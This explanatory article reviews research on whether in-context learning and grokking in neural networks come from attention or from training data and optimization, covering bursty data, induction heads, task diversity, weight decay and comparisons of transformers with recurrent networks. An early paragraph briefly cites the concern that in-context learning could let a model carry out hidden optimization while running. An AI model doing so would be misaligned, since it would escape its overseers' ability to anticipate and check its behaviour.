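# Whether in-context learning and grokking depend on attention or on data and optimization

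## In-context learning, grokking and what "depends on attention" can mean

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to do a new task from examples or information in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Grokking is a rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples almost perfectly. Both became known through transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer differs from older designs mainly in an operation called attention, so attention is a plausible cause of both behaviours. The other possible causes are the data and the training procedure.

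In-context learning and grokking are associated with transformers partly because of when they were discovered. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI transformer with 175 billion weights, and made in-context learning widely known. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the ability appeared in language models just as transformers were replacing recurrent networks. Models and datasets were also growing in those years. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking, in a paper of that name, in a much smaller transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, trained on arithmetic tables. They described their subject as "phenomena that we believe to be architecture-agnostic", but all their experiments used transformers.

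This question matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long input harder to anticipate, and that it could one day let a model carry out hidden optimization while running. They also worry that a dangerous ability could form abruptly during training, as other abilities have. Their evidence comes from transformers, but recurrent designs have returned to industrial-scale language models, as Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) note in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*. A safety result that rests on attention may fail for these recurrent models, while one that rests on data and optimization is more likely to carry over.

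### Two senses of in-context learning

The first sense concerns particular tasks. In what Brown and colleagues call the few-shot setting, the input holds some worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. In one test, they gave GPT-3 a few examples of the format and then defined an invented word, "Gigamuru", as a type of Japanese musical instrument. GPT-3 produced a sentence about an uncle's gift that the speaker loves to play at home. Because the word was invented, its meaning had to come from the input. If they had asked for a sentence with "violin" without defining it, the meaning would have had to come from the weights. Chan and colleagues call that second route in-weights learning.

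Most real answers mix the two. To write the Gigamuru sentence, GPT-3 also used English grammar and the fact that people play instruments, both of which it had learned in training. Brown and colleagues left open how much few-shot examples teach the model a new task and how much they only help it recognize one it has already learned. They thought the model likely learns to use invented words from the examples, but had clearly learned to translate during training.

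Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning and in-weights learning separately, using images of handwritten characters. To test in-context learning, they took characters absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so the model could work out the right label only from the examples in the input. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels and left the tested character out of the examples, so the model had to rely on its weights.

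The second sense of in-context learning is statistical. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that follows. Loss tends to fall as the text goes on, because there is more context. Olsson and colleagues measure this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means more benefit from context. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had already compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, by position in the text. The LSTMs matched the transformers on early tokens but did worse on later ones, which suggests that architecture matters for at least this sense of in-context learning.

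The two measures are related, but falling loss reflects everything the context offers, including topic, names and style, while few-shot accuracy measures performance on one chosen task. A model with higher few-shot accuracy also has not necessarily gained more from the examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with a looped one, which applies the same layers repeatedly. On school mathematics problems, the looped model was ahead at every number of examples, but the ordinary one gained more from the later examples and had almost caught up at eight.

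It also matters whether the training was designed to produce in-context learning. GPT-3 acquired it as a by-product of predicting text. Earlier work on meta-learning produced something similar on purpose, by training networks on sequences in which the correct labels changed from one sequence to the next. Many small-scale experiments do the same, and their successes show that a network can learn in context, but not that it would learn to do so from ordinary text.

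### Grokking and weight decay

The standard grokking task is addition modulo 97, which Quanta Magazine (2024) likens to adding hours on a clock face with 97 numbers. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 96, and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by 97. For example, 90 + 10 gives 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. Experimenters train it on some of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs and test it on the rest.

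Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained on 1,882 pairs and tested on the other 7,527. In their reference run, a plain feed-forward network with no attention reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs at step 1,000, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Test accuracy stayed low, at about 20%, for thousands more steps and passed 99% only at step 33,000, a grokking delay of 32,000 steps. Guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%, so the network had already learned something during the low stretch, although the paper describes its accuracy then as near chance.

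The best-known curves are more extreme. Power and colleagues trained their transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but there was very little sign of generalization before step 100,000, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. The delay was long partly because they chose to leave out weight decay for this demonstration. They also found that the training and test curves stay closer together on larger training sets.

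Weight decay shrinks a network's weights towards zero during training. At each step the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, moves every weight w in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay also subtracts ηλw, where η is the learning rate (the size of a step) and λ is the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues mostly used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which takes 0.1% off every weight at every step. At that rate, a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would shrink to about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. Weight decay is a form of regularization, meaning any measure that discourages a network from merely memorizing. On one of their tasks, it more than halved the number of training examples needed, compared with most other interventions they tried.

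### Attention and the alternatives to it

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the operation as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each position in the input is represented by a vector. From this vector the layer computes three others, called the query, the key and the value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. To update a position, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position to score how well they match. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and would make training unstable. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In a language model, a mask removes later positions, so each token uses only itself and earlier tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence*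 (2026) describes the result as a content-addressable memory, in which the layer retrieves information based on the match between query and key rather than from a fixed location.

The other half of a transformer layer is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An MLP computes h′ = φ(Wh + b) several times, where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of weights and φ is a simple non-linear function. Inside a transformer, it works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. An MLP can also be used on its own if the input has a fixed size. For modular addition, Manir and Rupa's model looks up a learned vector for each of the two numbers, adds the vectors, and passes the sum through an MLP.

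Recurrent models handle sequences differently. They go through the input one step at a time and update a memory. An LSTM (long short-term memory network, from 1997) keeps a memory vector c and updates it by

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and g is the new content. The "gates" f and i hold numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous output. They set how much old memory stays and how much new content enters.

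A state-space model is a modern relative with a simpler update. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* defines it by two equations:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here x is the input, h the memory and y the output. In Mamba, the best-known example, the matrices A, B and C vary with the input, which lets the model keep some tokens and discard others. Substituting the first equation into itself shows that an early input xₛ contributes CₜᵀAₜAₜ₋₁…Aₛ₊₁Bₛxₛ to a later output yₜ. So a state-space model also forms a weighted sum over earlier inputs, but each input's contribution passes through every memory update in between and fades if the A matrices shrink what they multiply.

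The size of the memory matters most for the comparison. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier position, so its memory grows with the input. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* describes state-space models, by contrast, as compressing the input into a state of fixed size. In an associative recall task, for example, the input might be A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2, followed by C, and the right answer is 7. A transformer still has all twelve earlier positions available when the final C arrives. A recurrent model must already have all six pairs in its memory, because nothing indicated beforehand which one would matter. Six pairs fit easily in a fixed-size state, but several thousand may not.

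The line between attention and recurrence is not entirely sharp. Linear attention, described in course notes from Notre Dame, replaces the softmax with a function that splits into separate factors for query and key. The layer can then keep running sums instead of the full list of keys and values, so its memory stays a constant size, as in a recurrent network. "Attention" here means standard softmax attention unless a study specifies otherwise.

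### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who writes that a behaviour depends on attention could mean any of four things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

- The behaviour cannot occur without attention. One clear success in a network without attention refutes this, however much tuning the success took. Failures support it only weakly, since another learning rate or a larger memory might have worked.
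- Attention alone is enough for the behaviour, whatever the data and training. Here one failing transformer is a refutation, and there are such cases. Chan and colleagues found no in-context learning in transformers whose training data lacked certain properties, such as items that recur in bursts. Okpekpe and Orvieto report 2% accuracy on a form of associative recall for a model with a single attention layer, and 99% once they added a convolution, an operation that mixes each position with its near neighbours.
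- Attention makes the behaviour easier, faster or stronger. This is a matter of degree, so the evidence has to be quantities: training steps, examples needed, or the share of settings that work. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL*, report both the best run of each architecture and the average over runs. Some of their recurrent networks were competitive only under a few lucky settings. The best run bears on what is possible, the average on what is easy.
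- Attention determines the internal mechanism. Two networks can give identical answers by different computations, so accuracy cannot decide this one. Researchers have to look inside, as Olsson and colleagues did when they identified "induction heads", parts of attention layers that continue repeated patterns.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, grokking might well occur in an MLP and still, in a transformer, use circuitry that needs attention. Two labels are useful for the first and third claims. A behaviour is attention-specific if researchers have found it only in models with attention, and attention-favoured if it also occurs without attention but occurs more easily, faster or more strongly with it. A behaviour's label can change when someone tests another model.

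### Why one comparison settles little

If a transformer and another network are trained on the same task and one does better, attention may not be the reason, because the two usually differ in other ways as well. Lee and colleagues avoided published pretrained models because those also differ in capacity, length of training and quality of data. Training both networks from scratch does not remove the problem, because a setting that suits one architecture may severely hurt another's performance.

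The learning rate is the clearest case. Okpekpe and Orvieto ran more than 3,000 training runs on recall and copying tasks. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba scored near zero at most of them and near the maximum in a narrow window. An earlier study had tried only a few widely spaced rates. Such a search can miss the window, so a reader could easily conclude that recurrent models lack the capacity for these tasks. Tuning does not always close a gap completely. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), Mamba-2 scored 0.867 on recall and another fixed-memory design scored 0.967 when both used the same learning rate. With the best rate for each, the scores were 0.955 and 1.000, so tuning removed about half of the gap.

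Models with the same number of weights can divide them differently between depth and width, and this can change the result of a comparison. On the copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto's transformer with 150 million weights reached 100% accuracy. A Mamba model of the same size reached 16% with 24 layers and 100% with 12 wider layers. An experimenter who had tried only the 24-layer version would have reported a large advantage for attention, which disappears with the wider version.

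The same difficulty arises with weight decay in grokking studies. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimated that grokking becomes likely within a fixed training time above a weight decay of about 0.016 for a small transformer and 0.051 for an MLP. If both were trained at 0.03, one would expect most of the transformers to grok and most of the MLPs not to. This difference would look like a dependence on attention, but it would disappear at a higher weight decay.

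In an early comparison by Manir and Rupa, the transformer's grokking delay was 2.18 times the MLP's. After they corrected the transformer's weight decay and learning rate, the ratio fell to 1.11, with mean delays over five runs each of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the MLP. The remaining difference could easily be noise, since the transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 22,565 steps. Even so, the comparison does not isolate attention. The two networks used different optimizers, and the same weight decay has different effects under each. The MLP also adds the vectors for a and b at the start, so it treats a + b and b + a as the same by construction, while the transformer had to learn this.

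## Experiments that change the training data

The most direct way to measure how much the data matters is to keep the network the same and train it on different data. For in-context learning, researchers have mostly done this with artificial datasets, in which they can vary one property at a time. For grokking, they have most often varied the size of the training set.

### Handwritten characters with permanent labels

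Chan and colleagues worked with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. They gave each character a numeric label that stayed the same throughout training. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query. A 12-layer transformer had to predict the query's label.

In what they called bursty sequences, the query's character also appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second character appeared three times as well, because otherwise the network could have succeeded by repeating the most common label. If letters stand for images, a bursty sequence might look like this:

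K 412, M 97, K 412, R 1105, M 97, K 412, T 38, M 97, K ?

The network can reach the answer, 412, in two ways. It can look back for earlier images of K and copy the number that follows them, which is in-context learning. K also has the label 412 in all the other training sequences, so the network can instead memorize the pair and ignore the context, which is in-weights learning. Both methods give the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour either.

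The two tests separate these routes. A sequence from the in-context test has four examples each of two new characters:

P 0, Q 1, Q 1, P 0, P 0, Q 1, P 0, Q 1, Q ?

The answer is 1, and guessing is right half the time. In the in-weights test, guessing is right only about once in 1,600 tries, because any label from training could be the answer.

The remaining training sequences were non-bursty, with characters drawn at random. With 1,600 characters, the query's character appears among eight random ones only about 0.5% of the time, so the context is almost always useless and the network can lower its loss only by memorizing. The share of bursty sequences therefore controls how often the context helps. When Chan and colleagues raised this share, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. Some networks learned in context early in training but gradually came to rely more on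 memory, an effect called transience.

They then fixed the bursty share at 90% and increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Seeing each character less often cannot fully explain the weaker in-weights learning, because the network with 1,600 characters memorized more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each. When they rotated and mirrored the images to make 12,800 classes, in-context learning improved again. They warned that some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so one image could have several labels, which might have contributed to the gain.

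In another experiment, each character had several possible labels. The experimenters picked one at random for each sequence and used it throughout, much as an ambiguous word tends to keep one meaning within a text. The more labels a character had, the stronger the in-context learning. This makes sense, because memory can only narrow the answer to a few candidates, while an earlier example in the sequence shows which one is correct.

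The last of these experiments varied how much the images of one character differed, from a single repeated image, through copies with added noise, to the full set of 20 drawings by different people. To the researchers' surprise, in-context learning emerged more strongly with more variation. Variation makes a character harder to recognize both from context and from memory, but it impaired recognition from memory more.

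### A skewed distribution allows both kinds of learning

In all these experiments, whatever strengthened in-context learning weakened in-weights learning, and no network kept both. Large language models clearly do both, so something about their training data must differ, or something about the models. Chan and colleagues tried one property of language that they had left out. Up to this point every character had been equally common, whereas a few words make up a large part of any text and most words are rare. A Zipfian distribution describes this pattern:

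p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

Here x is a class's rank, with 1 for the most common, and α sets how skewed the distribution is. At α = 0, all 12,800 classes are equally common. At α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of appearances. At α = 3, the top three account for 97%.

With no skew, the networks learned in context and memorized nothing. As the skew (α) increased, in-context learning declined and the networks began to memorize the ten most common classes. At α = 1, they did well at both. They did not memorize the rare classes at any α. This suggests that the networks store common classes in their weights, while the many rare classes keep in-context learning useful.

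Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. The match is suggestive, but Chan and colleagues caution that the balance point may shift under a different training regime. The result also depends somewhat on the scoring. The main test compares only the network's scores for the two labels in the context. When networks could give any label, those trained at α = 1 were still well above chance. They did relatively worse, though, because they had both abilities but did not reliably use the right one, and so often gave a label that was not in the context.

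A similar trade-off appears in pretrained language models. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, database queries and a task that turns sentences into formal commands. They put up to five solved examples before the problem in each training input and varied how they chose them. Models trained with random examples gradually lost their ability to use a relevant one, and when the context contained a close match, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. Models trained with the most similar examples usually learned less of the task in their weights and were more prone to copy an answer from the context, whether or not it belonged to a matching input.

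Malu and colleagues got good results across the range by mixing random contexts, similar contexts, and contexts with one similar example among random ones. In the last kind, the model has to work out which example is relevant. Chan and colleagues' second repeated character has a similar effect because the network must match the query to the right images before it copies. Malu and colleagues' language models could already learn in context before fine-tuning, so their experiment tests what preserves the ability rather than how it first arises.

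### Repeated word pairs and induction heads

Running text has no image-label pairs, so burstiness needs a different definition there. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) based their definition on repeated pairs of tokens. They studied when transformers form induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of the token that followed it. To detect these heads, they fed the model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how much attention each token in the second copy gave to the token that had followed it in the first. This measures one mechanism behind in-context learning, so it is only a proxy for the ability itself.

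Burstiness can be split into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four repeats are reliable, so the reliability is 0.5.

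Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small transformers on artificial text, each with its own combination of the two. They generated the text from the statistics of real word pairs and imposed the chosen values on the second half of each 64-token sequence. Induction heads formed when the reliability P_B was above a boundary that depended on the frequency P_A:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^−0.378

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of the repeats have to be reliable. If only 1% are repeats, the figure rises to about 89%. The boundary comes from a smooth curve fitted to the 60 results, so individual models near it can fall on either side.

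Reliability matters more than frequency in determining whether induction heads form. Repeated pairs make up 9% of tokens both in a text with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.9 and in one with the two values swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first. This is probably because copying the earlier continuation is right 90% of the time in the first text and only 10% of the time in the second.

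Repetition alone is not sufficient. In another experiment with fully artificial languages, the team made each token independent of the one before it. By their main measure, no induction heads formed even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed partial signs of them. The overall distribution of words mattered only near the boundary where induction heads begin to form. At frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.3, only a language with both a Zipfian distribution and groups of similar words produced them. Skew helped here, whereas Chan and colleagues found that more skew reduced in-context learning. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks and measures differ, but "Zipfian data promotes in-context learning" is too simple a summary of either study.

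### Predicting when induction heads form

For ordinary web text, Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict the timing of induction heads fairly well:

U = T / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before the heads begin to form. B is the batch size, the number of sequences the model reads per update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. T is a constant, e^13.26, or about 574,000.

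For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, B^0.37 is about 2.79 and C^0.62 about 73.5. The formula gives 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5), or roughly 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the model will have read about 46 million tokens. Over three runs with these settings the average was about 3,200 updates. The same comparison for other context sizes, all with a batch size of 16, looks like this:

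| Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed | Tokens read by then (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |

Across 35 models, the correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens was .986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C. Batch size and context size enter both sides of the comparison and would produce some correlation even if U were badly predicted. In a more demanding test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula on 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. They did this five times, and the formula accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still good given that it uses only two settings known before training starts.

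Model size, which ranged from 50 million to about 7 billion weights, made no significant difference. However, all the models above 350 million weights came from one family, Pythia, and had the same batch and context size, so the finding for large models rests on a single configuration.

Induction heads form only if the context is long enough to contain repeats. None formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, and more than 95% of texts that short had no repeated pair. The team also fixed the context length and selected text with or without repeats. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but did not make them form significantly earlier. When they form seems to depend mainly on how much text the model reads per update.

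### Whether longer contexts help or hurt

According to this law, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by about 35%. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They analysed a simplified transformer with two attention layers that reads N pairs of items and labels and then must give the label of one of the items. They proved, under several simplifying assumptions, that the time until an induction head forms grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

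The slowdown occurs because each attention layer spreads its attention evenly before training, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the layer retrieves. Learning where the second layer should attend also depends on what the first layer retrieves, which is equally diluted. The training signal is therefore proportional to 1/N², and the network takes correspondingly longer to learn.

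The two studies may disagree because they count different things. In Aoyama and colleagues' data, shown in the table above, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens when contexts are longer. Their law implies that the number of tokens grows as C^0.38. For Muşat and colleagues, time corresponds to the number of updates at a fixed learning rate. If each update uses a fixed number of sequences, each of length proportional to N, the number of tokens grows as N³.

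| | Updates when the context doubles | Tokens when the context doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | × 0.65 | × 1.3 |
| Muşat and colleagues | × 4 | × 8 |

The two results agree in direction if we count tokens, but an eightfold increase is much larger than 30%. They point in opposite directions if we count updates, which is the more natural reading of "time" in Muşat and colleagues' result. The number of tokens is not well defined in Muşat and colleagues' proof, because it assumes that every update uses the whole data distribution. More text cannot improve such an update, so the proof leaves out the main benefit that Aoyama and colleagues attribute to longer contexts.

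The tasks differ too. A language model predicts every token, so a longer text gives it more predictions and more repeated pairs to learn from. Muşat and colleagues' network makes one prediction per sequence regardless of length, and every added pair is another distractor. Aoyama and colleagues accept that longer contexts make retrieval harder, and suggest that this effect dominates once the benefits of extra text and repeats level off. Their data show some sign of this. Between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the observed number of updates fell by only about 11%, while the law predicts 35%. They also saw later formation at some large context sizes with a bigger batch, but could not tell whether harder retrieval was the cause.

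If dilution is the obstacle, burstiness may help by reducing it. Muşat and colleagues suggest that placing related items close together makes the context effectively shorter than its number of tokens, but they did not test this hypothesis.

### The number of different tasks

In the character experiments, the network has to match a new image to earlier ones and copy a label. Other tasks require it to work out a rule. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression, where one can calculate the best possible answer and compare the network's answer with it.

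Each task is a hidden vector w of eight numbers. The transformer receives up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector and y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. The training tasks came from a fixed list of M vectors, where M is the task diversity. The experiment tested how large M has to be before the transformer can handle vectors that were not on the list.

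There are two ideal methods to compare it with. The first assumes that w is on the training list. It gives each of the M vectors a weight according to how well it fits the pairs so far, and takes the weighted average. No method can do better on the training tasks, but it does badly on new ones. The second is ridge regression, which assumes that w could be any vector and estimates it as

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

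where X holds the inputs so far, y the outputs and σ² the variance of the noise. This is the best method for new tasks, and slightly worse than the list on the training tasks.

Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's predictions matched the list method. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by training on more sequences per task while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Below about 2^14 (16,384) tasks, more data made the transformer more like the list method, and so worse on new tasks. Above about 2^15 (32,768), more data made it more like ridge regression.

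Above the threshold, the network moved away from the list method as it trained. This is odd because the list method has the lower training loss, so more training should bring the network closer to it. The experimenters tested two mundane explanations. The first was that the transformer could not store thousands of vectors exactly, and that a blurred list happens to resemble ridge regression. But the transformer also outperformed a blurred list with the best possible amount of blur. The second was that the transformer needed more training, but when they trained a smaller one for four times as long, its threshold did not change.

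This is good evidence that the variety of tasks matters separately from the amount of data. But the threshold also depends on the model and its training. The smaller transformer had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, several times lower than that of the larger one, and stronger weight decay lowered the threshold further. The threshold also rose with problem difficulty, from roughly 2^14 tasks for vectors of 8 numbers to 2^16 for vectors of 32. These numbers do not translate into a requirement for language models' training data, because there is no agreed way to count the tasks in a body of text.

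### Modular arithmetic learned from context

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, brought the two phenomena together by turning the standard grokking problem into an in-context one. Each task is a rule of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

with its own hidden a and b, which gives 29² = 841 possible tasks. The transformer reads up to 32 examples (x, y, z) of one rule and predicts z for each. If a = 2 and b = 3, for example, it might see (4, 5, 23) and (10, 7, 12). In principle these two examples are enough to solve for a and b.

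He and colleagues trained on only some of the 841 rules and only a fraction of the possible inputs (x, y), so they could test networks separately on new inputs and new rules. They found all four combinations of success and failure on these two tests. For a six-layer transformer, the outcome depended on the fraction of inputs and the number of rules used in training. A larger fraction of inputs helped it with new inputs under familiar rules, as in ordinary grokking experiments. Training on more rules helped it with new rules, which it could solve once training included about 256 rules.

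In that second change, accuracy on the training rules fell as accuracy on new ones rose. He et al. think that with few rules, the network memorizes them all and only has to recognize which one applies. With many rules, they think it can't memorize them all and has to work out the rule from the examples. The results from a small two-layer transformer are consistent with this explanation, since it went straight from pure memorization to solving new rules, without the intermediate stage of handling new inputs under familiar rules.

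The arrangement of the training data mattered as much as its content. He et al. chose the training rules in sets of four whose values of a and b form a rectangle. They also gave every rule equal space in every batch and used the same inputs for all the rules. When they drew batches at random instead, the network could not learn any of the tasks.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 32 to 512 rules and 30% to 80% of the inputs. Their transformers also solved new rules on familiar inputs when trained on 256 or more rules, whatever the fraction of inputs. The hardest case, new rules on new inputs, worked only with the highest numbers of rules and a carefully chosen fraction of inputs. One of the two training methods they tried succeeded over a fairly wide range of fractions, and the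 other only at the largest ones. The threshold for new rules on familiar inputs therefore looks robust, but the data does not fully determine whether a model generalizes to new rules on new inputs.

### How much data a network needs to grok

In ordinary grokking experiments, the network learns a single operation, and the main choice about the data is what fraction of the operation's table to train on. With too little data, the network fits the training set but never generalizes. With somewhat more, it generalizes after a delay, and with plenty, it generalizes at about the same time as it fits the training set.

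Power and colleagues measured the region where generalization is delayed most closely, on an operation that combines rearrangements of five objects. When they trained on about 25% to 30% of the table, each 1% of data they removed increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing 5% makes generalization take five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, or fell slightly, so the growing delay comes almost entirely from slower generalization.

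Such steep growth also makes it hard to tell whether a network would generalize late or never. Power and colleagues ran most experiments for 100,000 updates, so a network that needs 150,000 would count as a failure, and removing a few percent of the data can cause that much delay. Other networks probably fail because they find no pattern in the data, in which case adding more does not help. On the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted time even with 95% of the table.

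Manir and Rupa describe their small training fraction, 20% of the addition table, as critical, because networks trained on larger fractions generalize without the usual delay. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment on arithmetic with integers written in base 8 or base 6, with each training set twice the size of the previous one and two runs at each size. Every run fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. With enough training integers, the model reached 90% accuracy on new integers at about the same time as it fitted the training set. With fewer, its accuracy on new integers rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90% until the end of the run.

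The boundary was between 4,000 and 8,000 integers in base 8, but only about 500 in base 6. The arithmetic is the same in both bases, so the amount of data a network needs depends heavily on how the numbers are written. A training fraction that produces grokking in one task is a poor guide to what another task needs.

Training on a fixed fraction of the table does not guarantee delayed generalization within one task either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports runs on modular division that all used half of the table. In 13,407 runs, the network generalized after fitting the training data. In 3,583, it generalized no later than it fit the data, and 370 were undecided. The runs differed in network size and in the prime used for the division. Part of the variation may still be due to the amount of data, because half of the table contains more examples for a large prime than for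 a small one. Reporting only the fraction can therefore hide the effect of the number of examples.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes a critical dataset size, above which a general solution is more efficient for the network than memorizing. If this is right, a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing when its training set shrinks far enough. Networks with 100% accuracy on the full table were then trained on a small part of it for another 100,000 steps. Their test accuracy fell, an effect the paper calls ungrokking. Training time alone cannot explain the drop, since the networks had already found the general solution and lost it only after the data changed.

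The critical size varies, though. Networks that lost part of their ability in this way ended at about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Finding a general solution seems to take more data than keeping one. The paper calls the critical size an oversimplified concept because the starting weights and the course of training also affect the outcome.

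### Attention as a constant

Chan and colleagues' main experiments all used transformers, as did those of Aoyama and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Power and colleagues. In each case the same architecture succeeded on some data and failed on other data, which is strong evidence that attention is not enough to produce in-context learning or grokking. These experiments don't show whether attention is necessary, because a network without it might respond to the same changes in the data in the same way, or fail on all of the datasets.

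Some of the data effects may depend on the architecture. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations such as x + y tend to need less data than similar asymmetric ones. They suspected that this is partly because transformers can easily learn a symmetric operation by ignoring the order of the inputs. A network that had to learn the symmetry another way might need to train on a different fraction of the operation table.

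Some of these experiments are also easier than others to repeat on networks without attention. Aoyama and colleagues' main measure is an attention weight, so their law has no direct equivalent in those networks. Tests that use only a network's answers can be run with or without attention. Chan and colleagues also ran theirs on two kinds of recurrent network, with 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences, and neither kind ever scored above chance on in-context learning.

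## In-context learning in models without attention

Chan and colleagues found that their recurrent networks failed to learn in context. This looks like good evidence that in-context learning needs attention, because the comparison was careful. They replaced the transformer with either a vanilla RNN, the simplest kind of recurrent network, or an LSTM. They kept the training sequences, the image and label encoders and the loss the same, and matched the number of layers, the width and the number of weights. They also searched over training settings for every architecture.

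The recurrent networks were worse than the transformer at in-weights learning as well as in-context learning. Chan and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that these networks failed to learn in context only because they tended to memorize, which works just as well on the training data. They concluded that in-context learning needs both suitable data and a suitable architecture.

Lee and colleagues reran the task with 13 architectures in 1,512 training runs and got a different result. Twelve of the architectures, including the vanilla RNN and the LSTM, learned in context in at least one run.

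### The character task with thirteen architectures

Lee and colleagues trained small versions of all 13 designs from scratch. Two are transformers, called GPT2 and Llama2 after the language models whose designs they copy, and only these two use standard softmax attention. The three recurrent networks are the vanilla RNN, the LSTM and the GRU, a close relative of the LSTM. LightConv and DynamicConv are convolutional, so each position takes a weighted sum over a fixed window of recent positions. S4, H3, Hyena and Mamba are state-space models or designs inspired by them, and RetNet and RWKV build on linear attention.

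Without bursty sequences, none of the 13 models learned in context. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding for transformers and extends it to networks without attention.

When half of the sequences were bursty, Llama2 and Hyena learned in context readily. Averaged over all runs, accuracy on new characters peaked at 77% for Llama2 and 70% for Hyena, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT2 did not show the same preference for in-context learning, although it also has attention. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two transformers differed because they represent position differently. When 90% of the sequences were bursty, GPT2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV also learned in context consistently. The other seven architectures mostly memorized even when every sequence was bursty.

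Four of the six architectures that reliably learn in context have no softmax attention, so attention doesn't separate the reliable architectures from the unreliable ones. The unreliable group includes all the older recurrent and convolutional designs, but also S4 and RetNet, which are much more recent.

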